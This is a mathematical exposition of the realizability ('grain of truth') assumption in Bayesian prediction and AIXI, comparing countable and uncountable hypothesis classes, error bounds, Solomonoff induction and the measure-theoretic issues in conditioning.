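# Realizability in Bayesian and AIXI-style agent theory, with countable and uncountable hypothesis classes

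## What a Bayesian agent assumes about the world

Realizability is the assumption that the process generating a learner's observations is among the hypotheses the learner started with. Most proofs that a Bayesian predictor or agent learns anything depend on it. The usual version assumes a countable set of hypotheses, meaning one whose members can be listed, and requires the true hypothesis to have a prior probability above zero. The theory of AIXI, an idealized agent Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses this version, as does much of agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and action.

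If a coin's unknown bias can be any real number between 0 and 1, a uniform prior gives every possible bias, including the true one, probability zero. This violates the assumption that the prior gives the truth positive probability, yet a Bayesian predictor with this prior still learns to forecast the next flip. Some kinds of learning therefore don't require that assumption, and anyone who states a realizability assumption has to decide what to require instead.

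### Laws, priors and mixtures

A predictor receives observations x₁, x₂, x₃, … one at a time, each from a finite alphabet, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. The examples here use the alphabet {0, 1}, with 1 for heads. This loses little generality, since anything a computer can store can be encoded as a string of bits.

A *law* is a probability measure μ over infinite sequences. It can be specified by giving, for every finite string, the probability μ(x₁…xₙ) that the sequence begins with that string. The empty string must have probability 1, and the probability of each string must equal the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. These numbers determine the probability of every event, including events about the infinite future such as "the fraction of heads tends to one half". A coin that lands heads with probability r gives a string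 with h heads and k tails the probability rʰ(1−r)ᵏ. The coin's flips are independent, but in general each symbol may depend on the whole past. A law can also be deterministic, with probability 1 on a single sequence.

Multiplying a predictor's forecasts along a string also gives a probability to every string. Predictors and data-generating mechanisms are therefore the same kind of object, so one can directly measure how far apart they are. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) bases its whole treatment on their being the same kind of object.

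A *hypothesis* here means a complete law, and a *hypothesis class* is a set of them. (Usage varies. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on AIXI and its relatives, also applies the word to a single event, such as "all ravens are black".) The *prior* w spreads a total weight of 1 over the class. For a countable class M the *mixture* is the weighted average

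ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(P) P(x₁…xₙ), summed over all P in M,

and the Bayesian predictor forecasts with the conditional probabilities of ξ. Bayes' rule supplies the weights after the string x:

w(P | x) = w(P) · P(x) / ξ(x).

A Bayesian mixture over three coins that land heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 might give each a prior weight of one third. Its first forecast for heads is the average, 0.5. If the flip comes up heads, updating multiplies each weight by the probability its coin gave to heads and divides by 0.5, which yields 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. The next forecast is 0.133 × 0.2 + 0.333 × 0.5 + 0.533 × 0.8 = 0.62. After eight heads in ten flips, the weights would be about 0.87 for the 0.8 coin, 0.13 for the fair coin and almost zero for the 0.2 coin.

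Bayes' rule updates each weight by multiplying it, so a weight of zero stays zero. The three-coin prior gives no weight to a bias of 0.6, so if the real coin has that bias, no run of flips will put any weight on it.

The even prior over all biases also gives the true bias weight zero, both before the first flip and after every flip. Its forecasts use an integral instead of a sum, and after k heads in n flips, the forecast probability of heads is (k+1)/(n+2). This is Laplace's rule, which he applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After eight heads in ten flips, it gives 0.75. As Ryabko recalls, these forecasts still converge to the true probability with probability 1, whichever coin is in use. Unlike the three-coin prior, which gives no weight to anything between 0.5 and 0.8, the even prior gives positive weight to every interval around the true bias of 0.6, however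 narrow.

### AIXI in outline

An agent's actions influence what it sees, so its hypotheses must take actions as inputs. An *environment* ν gives, for any history of actions and percepts and any next action, the probabilities of the next percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define the mixture environment as above, as the weighted sum of the environments in a countable class, and define AIXI as the optimal policy in that mixture. At every step, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, given that it will go on acting optimally. In the standard version, the class is, loosely, all computable environments, and the weights come from Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program for an environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*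 (2025) gives the exact class as the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A program can approximate their probabilities from below, and these probabilities may sum to less than one, as when a program stops printing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI averaged over all these environments under the prior, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. It also points out that AIXI is incomputable and therefore lies outside its own class of environments.

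### Countable and uncountable

AIXI's hypothesis class is countable because programs are. A program is a finite string over a finite alphabet, so one can list all programs of length one, then all of length two, and so on, and each program appears at some finite position. Leike describes how to turn this list of programs into a list of laws. Each program defines a machine, and when that machine receives fair coin flips as input, the probabilities of its possible outputs form a law, or a semimeasure if the machine may stop producing output.

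No such list exists for infinite binary sequences. For any proposed list, there is a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. This sequence differs from every entry, so it is not on the list. The real numbers between 0 and 1 can't be listed either, since each has a binary expansion (some have two, which requires a small repair to the argument). The possible biases of a coin are therefore uncountable, and so is the set of all laws. The biases whose digits a program can print are countable, although they lie arbitrarily close to every real number between 0 and 1.

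A prior can give positive weight to at most countably many hypotheses, so no prior over an uncountable class can give positive weight to every hypothesis in it.

### Two ways to measure error

Theorems about learning differ in how they compare the forecasts with the truth. *Total variation* is the largest gap between two laws in the probability of any event A:

D(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all events A.

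For a single flip of the 0.5 coin and the 0.8 coin, D = 0.3. For the entire infinite sequence of flips, D = 1, because the fraction of heads tends to 0.8 with probability one under one law and probability zero under the other. A predictor learns in total variation if the distance between its law and the true one, both conditioned on the observations so far, goes to zero. This requirement is demanding because it covers forecasts about the arbitrarily distant future. It is still useful to an agent that plans because, as Leike notes, the expectations of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a suitably scaled sum of future rewards, differ by at most D under the two laws.

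*Log loss* looks only one step ahead at a time. It is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the forecast probabilities of the next symbol, summed over time. For a true law μ and a predictor ρ,

Lₙ(μ, ρ) = E Σₜ Σₐ μ(a | past) log₂ [μ(a | past) / ρ(a | past)] = E log₂ [μ(x₁…xₙ) / ρ(x₁…xₙ)],

where t runs from 1 to n, a runs over the alphabet, and E is the expectation under μ. If the true coin has bias 0.8 and the predictor always forecasts 0.5, the loss is 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.28 bits a flip, or some 278 bits after a thousand flips. The second form of the expression explains much of its popularity in proofs: a sum of a thousand separate forecasting errors collapses into one comparison between the probabilities that the two laws give to the whole string. When the truth is a single deterministic sequence, μ gives it probability 1 and the log loss is simply −log₂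 ρ(x₁…xₙ).

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation over any fixed stretch of observations by the square root of half the divergence. For one flip of these two coins, the bound is 0.37 and the true distance is 0.3.

### Why some assumption is needed

Informally, a problem is *realizable* when the hypothesis class covers the true law. Ryabko takes this to mean that the unknown law μ belongs to the class, and he asks for one predictor that succeeds whichever member μ is. In the non-realizable problem, μ can be anything, the members of the class serve only as predictors for comparison, and the weaker goal is to do not much worse than the best of them. Leike assumes that the true law belongs to a countable class. If the prior is positive on every member of that class, this assumption amounts to the "grain of truth" condition. Laplace's coin shows that "covers" can also have weaker meanings.

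Leike argues that realizability is a weak assumption when the class contains every computable environment, because current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories and a physical system of finite volume and energy holds only finite information. Genewein and colleagues reason similarly, relying on the conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process with finite resources, which they describe as widely accepted though disputed. Ryabko considers it a philosophical premise that all the probabilities in the world are computable, and says that someone who rejects it has no reason to regard predicting the computable laws as the final goal. Even if Leike is right, his argument defends a class whose mixture no computer can evaluate. A learner that can be run will have a much smaller class, and the computability of physics does not guarantee that this smaller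 class contains the true environment.

"Realizability" has another meaning in mainstream reinforcement-learning theory. There a learner often fits a function that estimates how much reward will follow each action, and realizability often means that the set of functions available to it contains the optimal value function, which gives the highest expected future reward attainable from each situation. In a world where every reward is zero, any set that contains the zero function meets this condition, even if the observations are intricate and the learner cannot predict them. A Bayesian agent in the same world satisfies realizability only if its class covers the law of those observations. In the other direction, the true environment determines the optimal value function, but a learner that works with value functions may have no hypotheses about environments. Anyone applying a theorem from one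 literature to the other should check which meaning it uses.

Every predictor needs some restriction on which sequences the world can produce. For any predictor ρ, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, the symbol to which ρ gives the lowest probability. With |X| symbols in the alphabet, that probability is at most 1/|X|, so ρ gives the first n symbols a probability of at most |X|⁻ⁿ, and its log loss is at least n log₂ |X|. On binary data, this means a loss of at least one bit at every step. A predictor that ignores the data and always gives each symbol probability 0.5 loses exactly one bit per step on any binary sequence, so no learning method has a lower worst-case loss over all binary sequences.

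The sequence can be simple, as it is if we apply the construction to the three-coin mixture and settle ties in favour of tails. The mixture first gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the first symbol is tails. The probability of heads then drops to 0.38, so the next symbol is heads. This returns the probability to 0.5, and the sequence alternates between tails and heads forever. The mixture loses one bit on each tails and more than one on each heads (about 1.4 bits the first time). If we added the alternating sequence to the class as a fourth hypothesis, the new mixture would soon predict it almost perfectly, but the construction would then produce another sequence on which the new mixture fails.

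A theorem that guarantees success under every law must cover the law that always produces the symbol the predictor least expects. There is probably no reason to expect nature to follow that law, but this is an argument for explicitly assuming that it doesn't. A theorem that guarantees success under most laws needs some way to weigh laws against each other, which means a prior or something that serves the same purpose.

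The construction also shows that no predictor whose forecasts can be computed exactly, for example as fractions, succeeds on all computable sequences. Given a program that computes the forecasts of such a predictor ρ, a slightly longer program can run ρ and print the less likely symbol at each step, which produces a computable sequence on which ρ fails. Solomonoff's mixture can succeed on all computable sequences only because it is not itself computable.

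## Choosing a countable class and what it guarantees

We build a mixture the same way whether the class contains three coins or all computable laws. We list the hypotheses as P₁, P₂, P₃, …, give each a positive weight so that the weights sum to 1, and forecast with the weighted average ξ. On an infinite list, the i-th hypothesis could have weight 1/(i(i+1)), so the weights would be 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …. Equal weights are impossible there, since adding the same positive number infinitely many times gives an infinite sum. Most hypotheses on an infinite list therefore start with very little weight, and if one of them is true, its low starting weight makes the predictor's forecasts worse by an amount that we can calculate.

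The matching realizability assumption is that the true law μ appears somewhere on the list, so that the prior contains a *grain of truth*.

### From positive weight to a bound on errors

Write w for the weight of μ. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, and w · μ(x) is one of them. For every finite string x, therefore,

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x).

This inequality is called *dominance*. The three-coin mixture gives every string of flips at least a third of the probability the 0.8 coin gives it. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers dominance the most important property of the mixture, and the standard guarantees all follow from it.

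Rearranging gives ln [μ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ ln(1/w) for every string that μ can produce. The expectation of the left side, over strings of length n, is the log loss Lₙ(μ, ξ), now in natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat (one bit is about 0.693 nats). An average can't exceed a ceiling that holds for every string, so

Lₙ(μ, ξ) ≤ ln(1/w).

The right-hand side does not depend on the length n, so the same constant bounds the loss over ten flips and over infinitely many. If the 0.8 coin is the true one, the three-coin mixture loses at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats (1.58 bits) in total, far less than the predictor that always forecasts 0.5.

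The log loss is a sum of one-step divergences, and Pinsker's inequality turns each of them into an ordinary forecasting error. On binary data, let pₜ be the true probability of heads at step t, given the past, and qₜ the mixture's forecast. The total variation distance for that one flip is |pₜ − qₜ|, so (pₜ − qₜ)² is at most half the divergence at step t. Adding up all the steps gives

E Σₜ (pₜ − qₜ)² ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

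Since the expected sum is finite, the sum is finite with probability 1, and the errors must go to zero. Each step with an error above ε adds more than ε² to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most ln(1/w)/(2ε²).

If the true law has weight w = 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, the total log loss is at most 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.93 nats, and the expected sum of squared errors is at most 3.47. The expected number of steps on which the forecast is wrong by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 347 in total.

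The bound limits the number of large errors but not their timing. Suppose a class contains two equally weighted hypotheses, one in which a coin always lands heads and one in which it lands heads a million times and tails from then on. The mixture forecasts perfectly for a million flips, gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next one, and is perfect again afterwards. Its total loss is ln 2, the most the bound allows, and all of it falls on flip 1,000,001. The bound alone therefore can't guarantee good forecasts by a particular date.

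A low average could also hide rare runs with very many errors. Hutter reports a sharper result for a related measure, the squared Hellinger distance, which sums (√ξ − √μ)² over the possible next symbols. Its expected total over all time steps is also at most ln(1/w), and the probability that the total exceeds this bound by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). At w = 2⁻¹⁰ and c = 10, the chance of a total above 16.93 is below 0.7 percent.

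Much stronger limits hold when μ is deterministic and the learner guesses the most probable symbol under ξ. When a guess is wrong, the actual symbol had probability at most one half under ξ, so each mistake at least halves ξ(x₁…xₙ). By dominance, this probability never drops below w, so if w = 2⁻¹⁰ the learner makes at most ten mistakes. Leike derives this count in the same way.

Good forecasts lead to good decisions, at least when the decisions don't influence the data. Suppose each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next symbol, and the learner always chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss under ξ. Hutter proves that the square root of the learner's expected total loss exceeds the square root of the expected total loss of someone who knows μ by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), which is 3.72 at w = 2⁻¹⁰. If someone who knows μ has an expected total loss of 10,000,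 the learner's is at most about 10,760.

No predictor can improve on the log-loss bound in general. Suppose 1,024 deterministic hypotheses each predict a different string for the first ten bits, and each has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. Any predictor's probabilities for these strings sum to 1, so it must give at least one string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ or less. If that string is the true one, the predictor's loss is at least ten bits.

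The mixture, which averages over hypotheses, has a much smaller error bound than a learner that forecasts with whichever single hypothesis currently has the highest posterior weight. For the single-hypothesis method, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, bound the expected total squared Hellinger distance by 21/w, compared with ln(1/w) for the mixture. At w = 2⁻¹⁰ the bounds are 21,504 and 6.93. Legg and colleagues also report that the single-hypothesis method's true error is smaller than its bound in many important cases, though in some constructed examples it does grow in proportion to 1/w.

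None of these results implies that the posterior settles on μ. If two hypotheses on the list make almost the same forecasts, the data may never separate them, but the predictions are good whichever one has the weight. Giving μ positive weight does guarantee learning in total variation. Any event with positive probability under μ then has positive probability under ξ, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this is sufficient. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses their result to prove that the forecasts converge. This proof gives no rate of convergence, while the proof through log loss gives explicit bounds.

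Dominance can hold without membership. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once to choose between the 0.2 coin and the 0.8 coin, and then flips the chosen coin forever. This process is a single law that is not among the three coins. Yet the three-coin mixture gives every string at least two thirds of the probability that this law gives it, so the log loss is at most ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 nats. Leike, following game theorists, applies the phrase "grain of truth" to dominance. When reading a proof, it helps to check whether it uses dominance or membership, since a proof that needs only the error bounds can assume dominance and leave open whether μ is on the list.

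### Solomonoff's class

A natural choice is the class of all computable laws, meaning every law μ for which a program can calculate μ(x) to any desired accuracy. This class is countable, and any positive weights on it produce a mixture ξ that dominates all its members. But no program can list the class. Suppose one could, and give the i-th law on its list the weight 2⁻ⁱ. Another program could then calculate ξ(x) to any accuracy, because all the laws after the i-th together contribute at most 2⁻ⁱ. With a small margin for rounding, the earlier construction, which prints the less likely symbol at each step, would yield a computable sequence on which the log loss of ξ grows without limit. But the law that produces this sequence would also be on the list, so dominance would keep that loss below a constant.

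Sterkenburg recounts that Hilary Putnam used a construction of this type in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Listing all programs and striking out the ones that don't define laws doesn't work either, because some programs run forever without an answer and no general procedure can recognize them.

Leonid Levin's solution, around 1970, was to keep the faulty programs. Suppose a machine reads a stream of fair coin flips and writes output bits that it can't take back, and ν(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. One such machine reads a single flip. On heads it prints 1s forever, and on tails it prints one 0 and then keeps running without printing anything more. Here ν(0) = 1/2, but ν(00) and ν(01) are both zero, so half of the probability is lost. A *semimeasure* is a function that allows such losses, so ν(x0) + ν(x1) can be less than ν(x) but never more. Running the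 machine on more inputs for longer gives estimates of ν(x) that never decrease and that converge to ν(x), although we never learn how far off they are. Functions that a program can approximate from below like this are *lower semicomputable*.

Every program text for such a machine now counts, even if the machine stalls, so the machines are easy to list. Legg and colleagues describe the lower semicomputable semimeasures as the smallest class that contains all computable hypotheses and that a program can list.

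The weights come from description length. Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another, and give ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)). These weights sum to at most 1 because a sequence of fair coin tosses, read as bits, begins with a given program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and it can begin with at most one program. Dominance only requires each weight to be positive, so it doesn't matter if the sum is less than 1.

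With these weights, the bound on log loss becomes K(μ) ln 2 nats, or K(μ) bits. Legg and colleagues interpret it as a comparison with teaching, in which a learner who finds the truth alone makes a total error no larger than the number of bits a teacher would need to state it. If the true law takes a kilobyte of code (8,000 bits), the learner's total loss is at most 5,545 nats, and the expected number of steps with an error above 0.1 is at most about 277,000.

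Solomonoff also defined his predictor more directly, as the probability that a universal machine, one that can imitate every other, prints a string beginning with x when its input is random coin flips. Leike cites a proof by Wood and colleagues that this is equivalent to a mixture with weights proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. Hutter argues that these weights are nearly unbeatable, because if some short program computes another set of weights w′, then K(μ) exceeds log₂(1/w′(μ)) by at most about that program's length. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the predictor is reliable. The same family of predictors also arises from other sources of random input, for which description lengths have no such clear role, and their reliability comes from dominance.

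The mixture over Levin's class is lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class. But a forecast is a ratio, ξ(x1)/ξ(x), and when the estimates of the numerator and the denominator both rise, the estimate of the ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate the forecasts from below. If one could, we would feed it longer and longer runs of 1s until its lower bound on the forecast for another 1 exceeded 0.5, then append a 0, go back to 1s, and repeat. Each wait ends because the mixture learns every computable sequence, including any finite string followed by 1s forever. But the sequence we build this way is also computable, and the mixture gives the wrong symbol a probability above 0.5 infinitely often, which contradicts its learning every computable sequence.

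The forecasts are only *limit computable*. A program can print a series of guesses that converges to the forecast, but the guesses may rise and fall, and there is no general way to tell when they are close. Solomonoff's normalization restores a proper probability measure by sharing the leaked probability among the possible next symbols, and it is also limit computable (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*). *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, but that a version within any fixed ε of the best expected reward is limit computable.

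More computing power does not by itself close the gap between a dominating mixture and its forecasts. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the gap reappears relative to any deterministic oracle, though oracles that randomize can close it. Readers who want a class other than Levin's can consult Hutter (2003), *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, which compares seven classes of measures and semimeasures and determines, for all 49 pairings, whether one contains a member that dominates everything in the other.

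A learner that runs in practice has to stop refining its guess at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the predictor is computable, and by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence on which it fails. The speed prior is a computable compromise that also divides each program's contribution by its running time. According to Leike, if some program prints a deterministic sequence and takes q(n) steps for the first n symbols, the speed prior gives those symbols a probability of at least a constant divided by q(n). Its log loss is then at most a constant plus ln q(n), a bound that keeps growing, though slowly when q is a polynomial.

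Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts an incomputable predictor should use semimeasures. The mixture over computable laws is a proper law, and the assumption that a computable law generates the data is easier to interpret than the assumption that a semimeasure does. He seems to be right for proofs that use only dominance, and the class of computable laws is enough for them. Levin's class is needed when a proof must list the hypotheses or approximate the mixture.

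### Reasons to prefer a countable class

One reason to choose a countable class is that the hypotheses are programs, which reflects the subject's origins in computer science. A computer can't store or print an arbitrary real number, let alone an arbitrary law, and Legg and colleagues regard general continuous classes as computationally intractable. A class of programs also has a ready-made prior based on program length.

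In a countable class, every member can also have positive prior weight. The effect is clearest for general statements such as "all ravens are black". Hutter supposes that each raven is black with an unknown probability θ and puts a uniform prior on θ. After 100 black ravens, the next one is black with probability 101/102, and the next 100 are all black with probability 101/201. But the probability that all future ravens are black is zero, however many black ones we have seen. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this the zero prior problem and concludes that any possible hypothesis, no matter how unlikely, needs a prior above zero. If we put half of the prior on θ = 1 and spread the rest uniformly, then θ = 1 has a posterior weight of 101/102 after 100 black ravens.

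Someone who gives θ = 1 positive prior weight will want to do the same for a fair coin and for a die that shows a six with probability 1/6. Hutter extends this to every computable θ, giving each the weight 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᶿ⁾, which replaces the continuous family with a countable one.

The error bound is a third reason to choose a countable class. On such a class the bound is a finite constant for each member, whereas for the usual families with d continuous parameters Hutter gives a log loss that grows roughly as (d/2) ln n. But the constant differs between members, and because the weights w on an infinite list must shrink towards zero, ln(1/w) has no upper limit over the class. Proving that one fixed limit on the number of errors holds for every member of an infinite class therefore needs a further argument.

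Finally, countability removes a technical question that can otherwise invalidate a proof. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that would reject an AI system's action when the risk of harm is too high. They assume a countable class of theories, with positive prior weight on the true one. They show that, for independent observations, the posterior weight of the true theory goes to 1. The theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm therefore eventually predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true one.

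Their proof relies on a theorem by Joseph Doob, which requires the probability of each event to be a measurable function of the theory, roughly one that we can average over the prior. This always holds on a countable class, where every set of theories can have a prior probability. Doob's conclusion can still fail for a set of theories with total prior weight zero. In a countable class, the true theory can't belong to such a set if it has positive prior weight, so the conclusion holds for it. Bengio and colleagues point out that this last step fails for uncountable classes, where the exceptional set may contain the true theory.

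Legg and colleagues give technical simplicity as one of their motives. These are all good reasons for a mathematician to work with a list of hypotheses, but they are not evidence that the list contains the true law.

### Uncomputable nature and enormous constants

The main objection is that nature need not be computable. As Sterkenburg recalls, the statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that computability restricts statisticians but not, as far as he knew, nature. The objection is strongest for physical constants. Only countably many numbers are computable, so a number drawn from a continuous distribution is uncomputable with probability 1.

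Hutter replies that discovering an uncomputable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. But the thesis in its original form concerns what anyone can calculate by following rules, and the claim that physical processes are computable is separate. Sterkenburg finds the physical claim hard to evaluate, and the arguments from physics that Leike and others offer for it are also hard to evaluate.

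An uncomputable constant in the true law does limited harm, because computable values lie arbitrarily close to it. Solomonoff's mixture still forecasts a coin with an uncomputable bias well in the long run, although the constant bound on its loss no longer applies. A law that is uncomputable in its whole structure, such as one whose symbols encode which programs halt, is a more serious problem because no computable hypothesis need come close to it. A defender can then make a claim about prediction methods instead of nature. Since dominance holds for every string, the mixture's loss on any data exceeds that of each computable predictor by at most a constant. Sterkenburg replies that if only computable predictors count as methods, the mixture is not a method either. This defeats the claim that Solomonoff found the best usable method, but the mixture remains an ideal standard of comparison.

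The other objection applies even when the true law is on the list. The constant in the bound, K(μ), depends on the choice of universal machine. For any two universal machines, the values of K differ by at most a fixed number of bits for every hypothesis, but that number can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines. For example, we can modify a universal machine so that the one-bit program "1" stands for some absurd hypothesis and every other program begins with a million zeros. The new machine is still universal, but if the true law is not the absurd one, its weight is now below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the bound permits a log loss of more than 693,000 nats.

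Hutter replies that the constant is of reasonable size for natural machines, where he counts 100 and perhaps even 2³⁰ as reasonable. A constant of 100 bits would be harmless in most applications, but with 2³⁰ bits the bound would allow some 37 billion steps with an error above 0.1. The reply is therefore only as strong as the argument for the smaller figure, and it depends on an informal idea of which machines are natural.

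Defenders can also reply that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run, since under any computable law the forecasts from all universal machines converge to the truth with probability 1. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to incomputability, which is to use a computable approximation. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation fails to converge on some computable sequence, so anyone who relies on one loses the convergence guarantee that the reply depends on. Convergence can also be very slow. Leike notes that on a computable sequence the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. A theorem about performance in finite time therefore has to fix the machine in advance or include the weight w explicitly in its conclusion.

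## Finding out which space is uncountable

Someone who objects to a convergence proof because "the probability space is uncountable" could mean the set of infinite histories, the set of values that one observation can take, or the set of hypotheses. For the three-coin predictor, there are uncountably many infinite histories, but only two possible observations per flip and three hypotheses. If we time the arrival of a bus, a single observation can be any positive real number, even with only two hypotheses about the buses. With a coin of unknown bias, each observation is heads or tails, but there are uncountably many hypotheses. Of these three sets, only the set of hypotheses must be countable for a prior to give every hypothesis positive weight.

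### Infinite histories

A fair coin gives any particular infinite sequence probability zero, because it gives the first n flips probability 2⁻ⁿ. We therefore can't find the probability that the fraction of heads tends to one half by adding up the probabilities of individual sequences. Instead, we start by assigning probabilities to *cylinder sets*. The cylinder set of a finite string x contains every infinite sequence that begins with x, and its probability is μ(x). We build all the other events that have probabilities by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions of these sets.

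*Countable additivity* extends the probabilities to these other events. It requires the probability of a union of countably many non-overlapping events to equal the sum of their probabilities. For example, the event "at least one tails" is the union of the cylinder sets of 0, 10, 110 and so on. Under a fair coin its probability is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the all-heads sequence has probability zero.

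The string probabilities can never conflict with this requirement. Howard (2006), in *Countable Additivity and the Foundations of Bayesian Statistics*, considers a tree of possible observations with finitely many branches at each node, and proves that every finitely additive probability on the events settled after finitely many observations is also countably additive. This holds because such an event can't be split into infinitely many non-empty events of the same kind. If it could, removing the pieces one by one would always leave part of the event. Since the tree branches finitely, some infinite sequence would survive every removal, so it would belong to the event but to none of the pieces, which is impossible.

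Carathéodory's extension theorem then gives exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences that matches the string probabilities. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) explains why there can't be two. The intersection of any two cylinder sets is either empty or a cylinder set, and probability measures that agree on such a family agree on every event in the σ-algebra it generates.

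Without countable additivity, the probabilities of finite strings don't determine a unique law on infinite sequences. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) proves that some finitely additive law on binary sequences makes each symbol 0 with probability 1, yet gives the sequence of all 0s probability zero. This law gives every finite string the same probability as the law that always produces 0s, so the two make identical forecasts forever and differ only on events that depend on infinitely many symbols.

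The semimeasures in Solomonoff's class can lose probability as strings get longer, so we must also decide how to treat the missing probability. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a semimeasure may have several extensions to infinite sequences, and obtains a unique law by also counting finite strings as complete histories. Under this approach, the machine that prints a single 0 after tails and then nothing more would assign probability one half to the history "0".

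The error bounds for a countable class hold however many infinite histories there are, because dominance and the bound on log loss involve only finite strings. A claim about the infinite future, such as learning in total variation, also needs countable additivity, which nearly all of probability theory assumes.

### Continuous observations

Suppose one hypothesis about the bus is that waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 1 per minute, and the other is that the rate is 0.25 per minute. Both give probability zero to a wait of exactly four minutes, so Bayes' rule in its usual form would divide zero by zero. We replace the probabilities with *densities*, which we integrate over an interval to get probabilities. At rate θ, the density of a wait of y minutes is θe^(−θy). At y = 4, this is 0.018 for the faster rate and 0.092 for the slower one. If the two hypotheses start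 with equal weights, their posterior weights are 0.17 and 0.83.

Accounting for the limited precision of a real clock shows why densities work. The two hypotheses assign probabilities of 0.0037 and 0.0184 to a wait between 3.9 and 4.1 minutes. With these probabilities, the ordinary form of Bayes' rule gives the same posterior weights as the densities did, to two decimal places. As the interval narrows, its width cancels out of the ratio.

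*A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (Yan, Mills and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a waiting time whose rate is unknown and continuous. The prior density for the rate is 4θe^(−2θ), which has mean 1. After a wait of y minutes, the posterior density is proportional to θ²e^(−(2+y)θ), which has mean 3/(2+y), or 0.5 after four minutes.

When a law has no density, we can still use a *regular conditional probability*, a rule that assigns a complete law for the unknown quantities to each possible observed value. Averaging these laws over the observed values gives back the original probabilities. Yan and colleagues explain that such a rule exists whenever the unknown quantities take values in a standard Borel space, which can be a space of real numbers, strings or infinite sequences of either.

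With continuous observations, the probabilities of individual strings may all be zero, so they no longer specify a law. Instead, we specify the distribution of the next observation given the past. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) uses, exactly one law on infinite histories agrees with all these distributions.

A grain of truth gives the same bound as before. If μ has weight w, the mixture's density is at least w times the density of μ, so the log loss, now computed from densities, is at most ln(1/w). Rounding the observations, as every digital instrument does, avoids the need for densities, and the same bound holds at any level of rounding.

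The remaining difference is that probability theory fixes the conditional laws only up to events of probability zero. In their bus example, Yan and colleagues replace the posterior after a wait of exactly 42 with an unrelated distribution, and the result is still a valid version of the conditional density. This does no harm if waits of exactly 42 never occur. But suppose the timer sometimes jams and displays 42, and no hypothesis in the class allows for jamming. The agent then has to condition on an event to which its mixture assigns probability zero, and Bungert and Wacker (2020) note in *The lion in the attic* that almost any probability measure could serve as the answer. Dominance rules this out, because any event with probability zero under the mixture then also has probability zero under the true law.

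### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Conditioning on an event of probability zero is ambiguous unless we say which measurement revealed it. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) describes an object equally likely to be anywhere on the globe. We learn that it lies on a particular meridian and ask for the probability that it is within 30° of the equator.

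We could approximate the meridian by a thin wedge between two lines of longitude or by a thin strip of constant width. Both shrink to the same line, but they give different probabilities of being within 30° of the equator. The wedge is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, so half of its area lies within 30° of the equator, and the probability is 1/2. Equal lengths of the strip have equal probability, and 60 of the 180 degrees from pole to pole lie within 30° of the equator, so the probability is 1/3.

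According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov concluded that we can't condition on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero. Conditioning on a great circle gives a definite answer only when the circle is part of a division of the whole sphere into such circles. Émile Borel demanded a realistic description of the measurement. Trésor and Lukashchuk make this description part of the model by having the modeller choose a measure of distance along with the prior. If the instrument's error is a distance on the ground, the strip is appropriate, and if it is a distance on a map whose axes are latitude and longitude, the wedge is. Trésor and Lukashchuk simulated measurements of an object's orientation with a known type of error. Their 90 percent intervals contained the truth about 90 percent of the time when the analysis used the matching measure of distance,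 but using the other measure could move that rate away from 90 percent.

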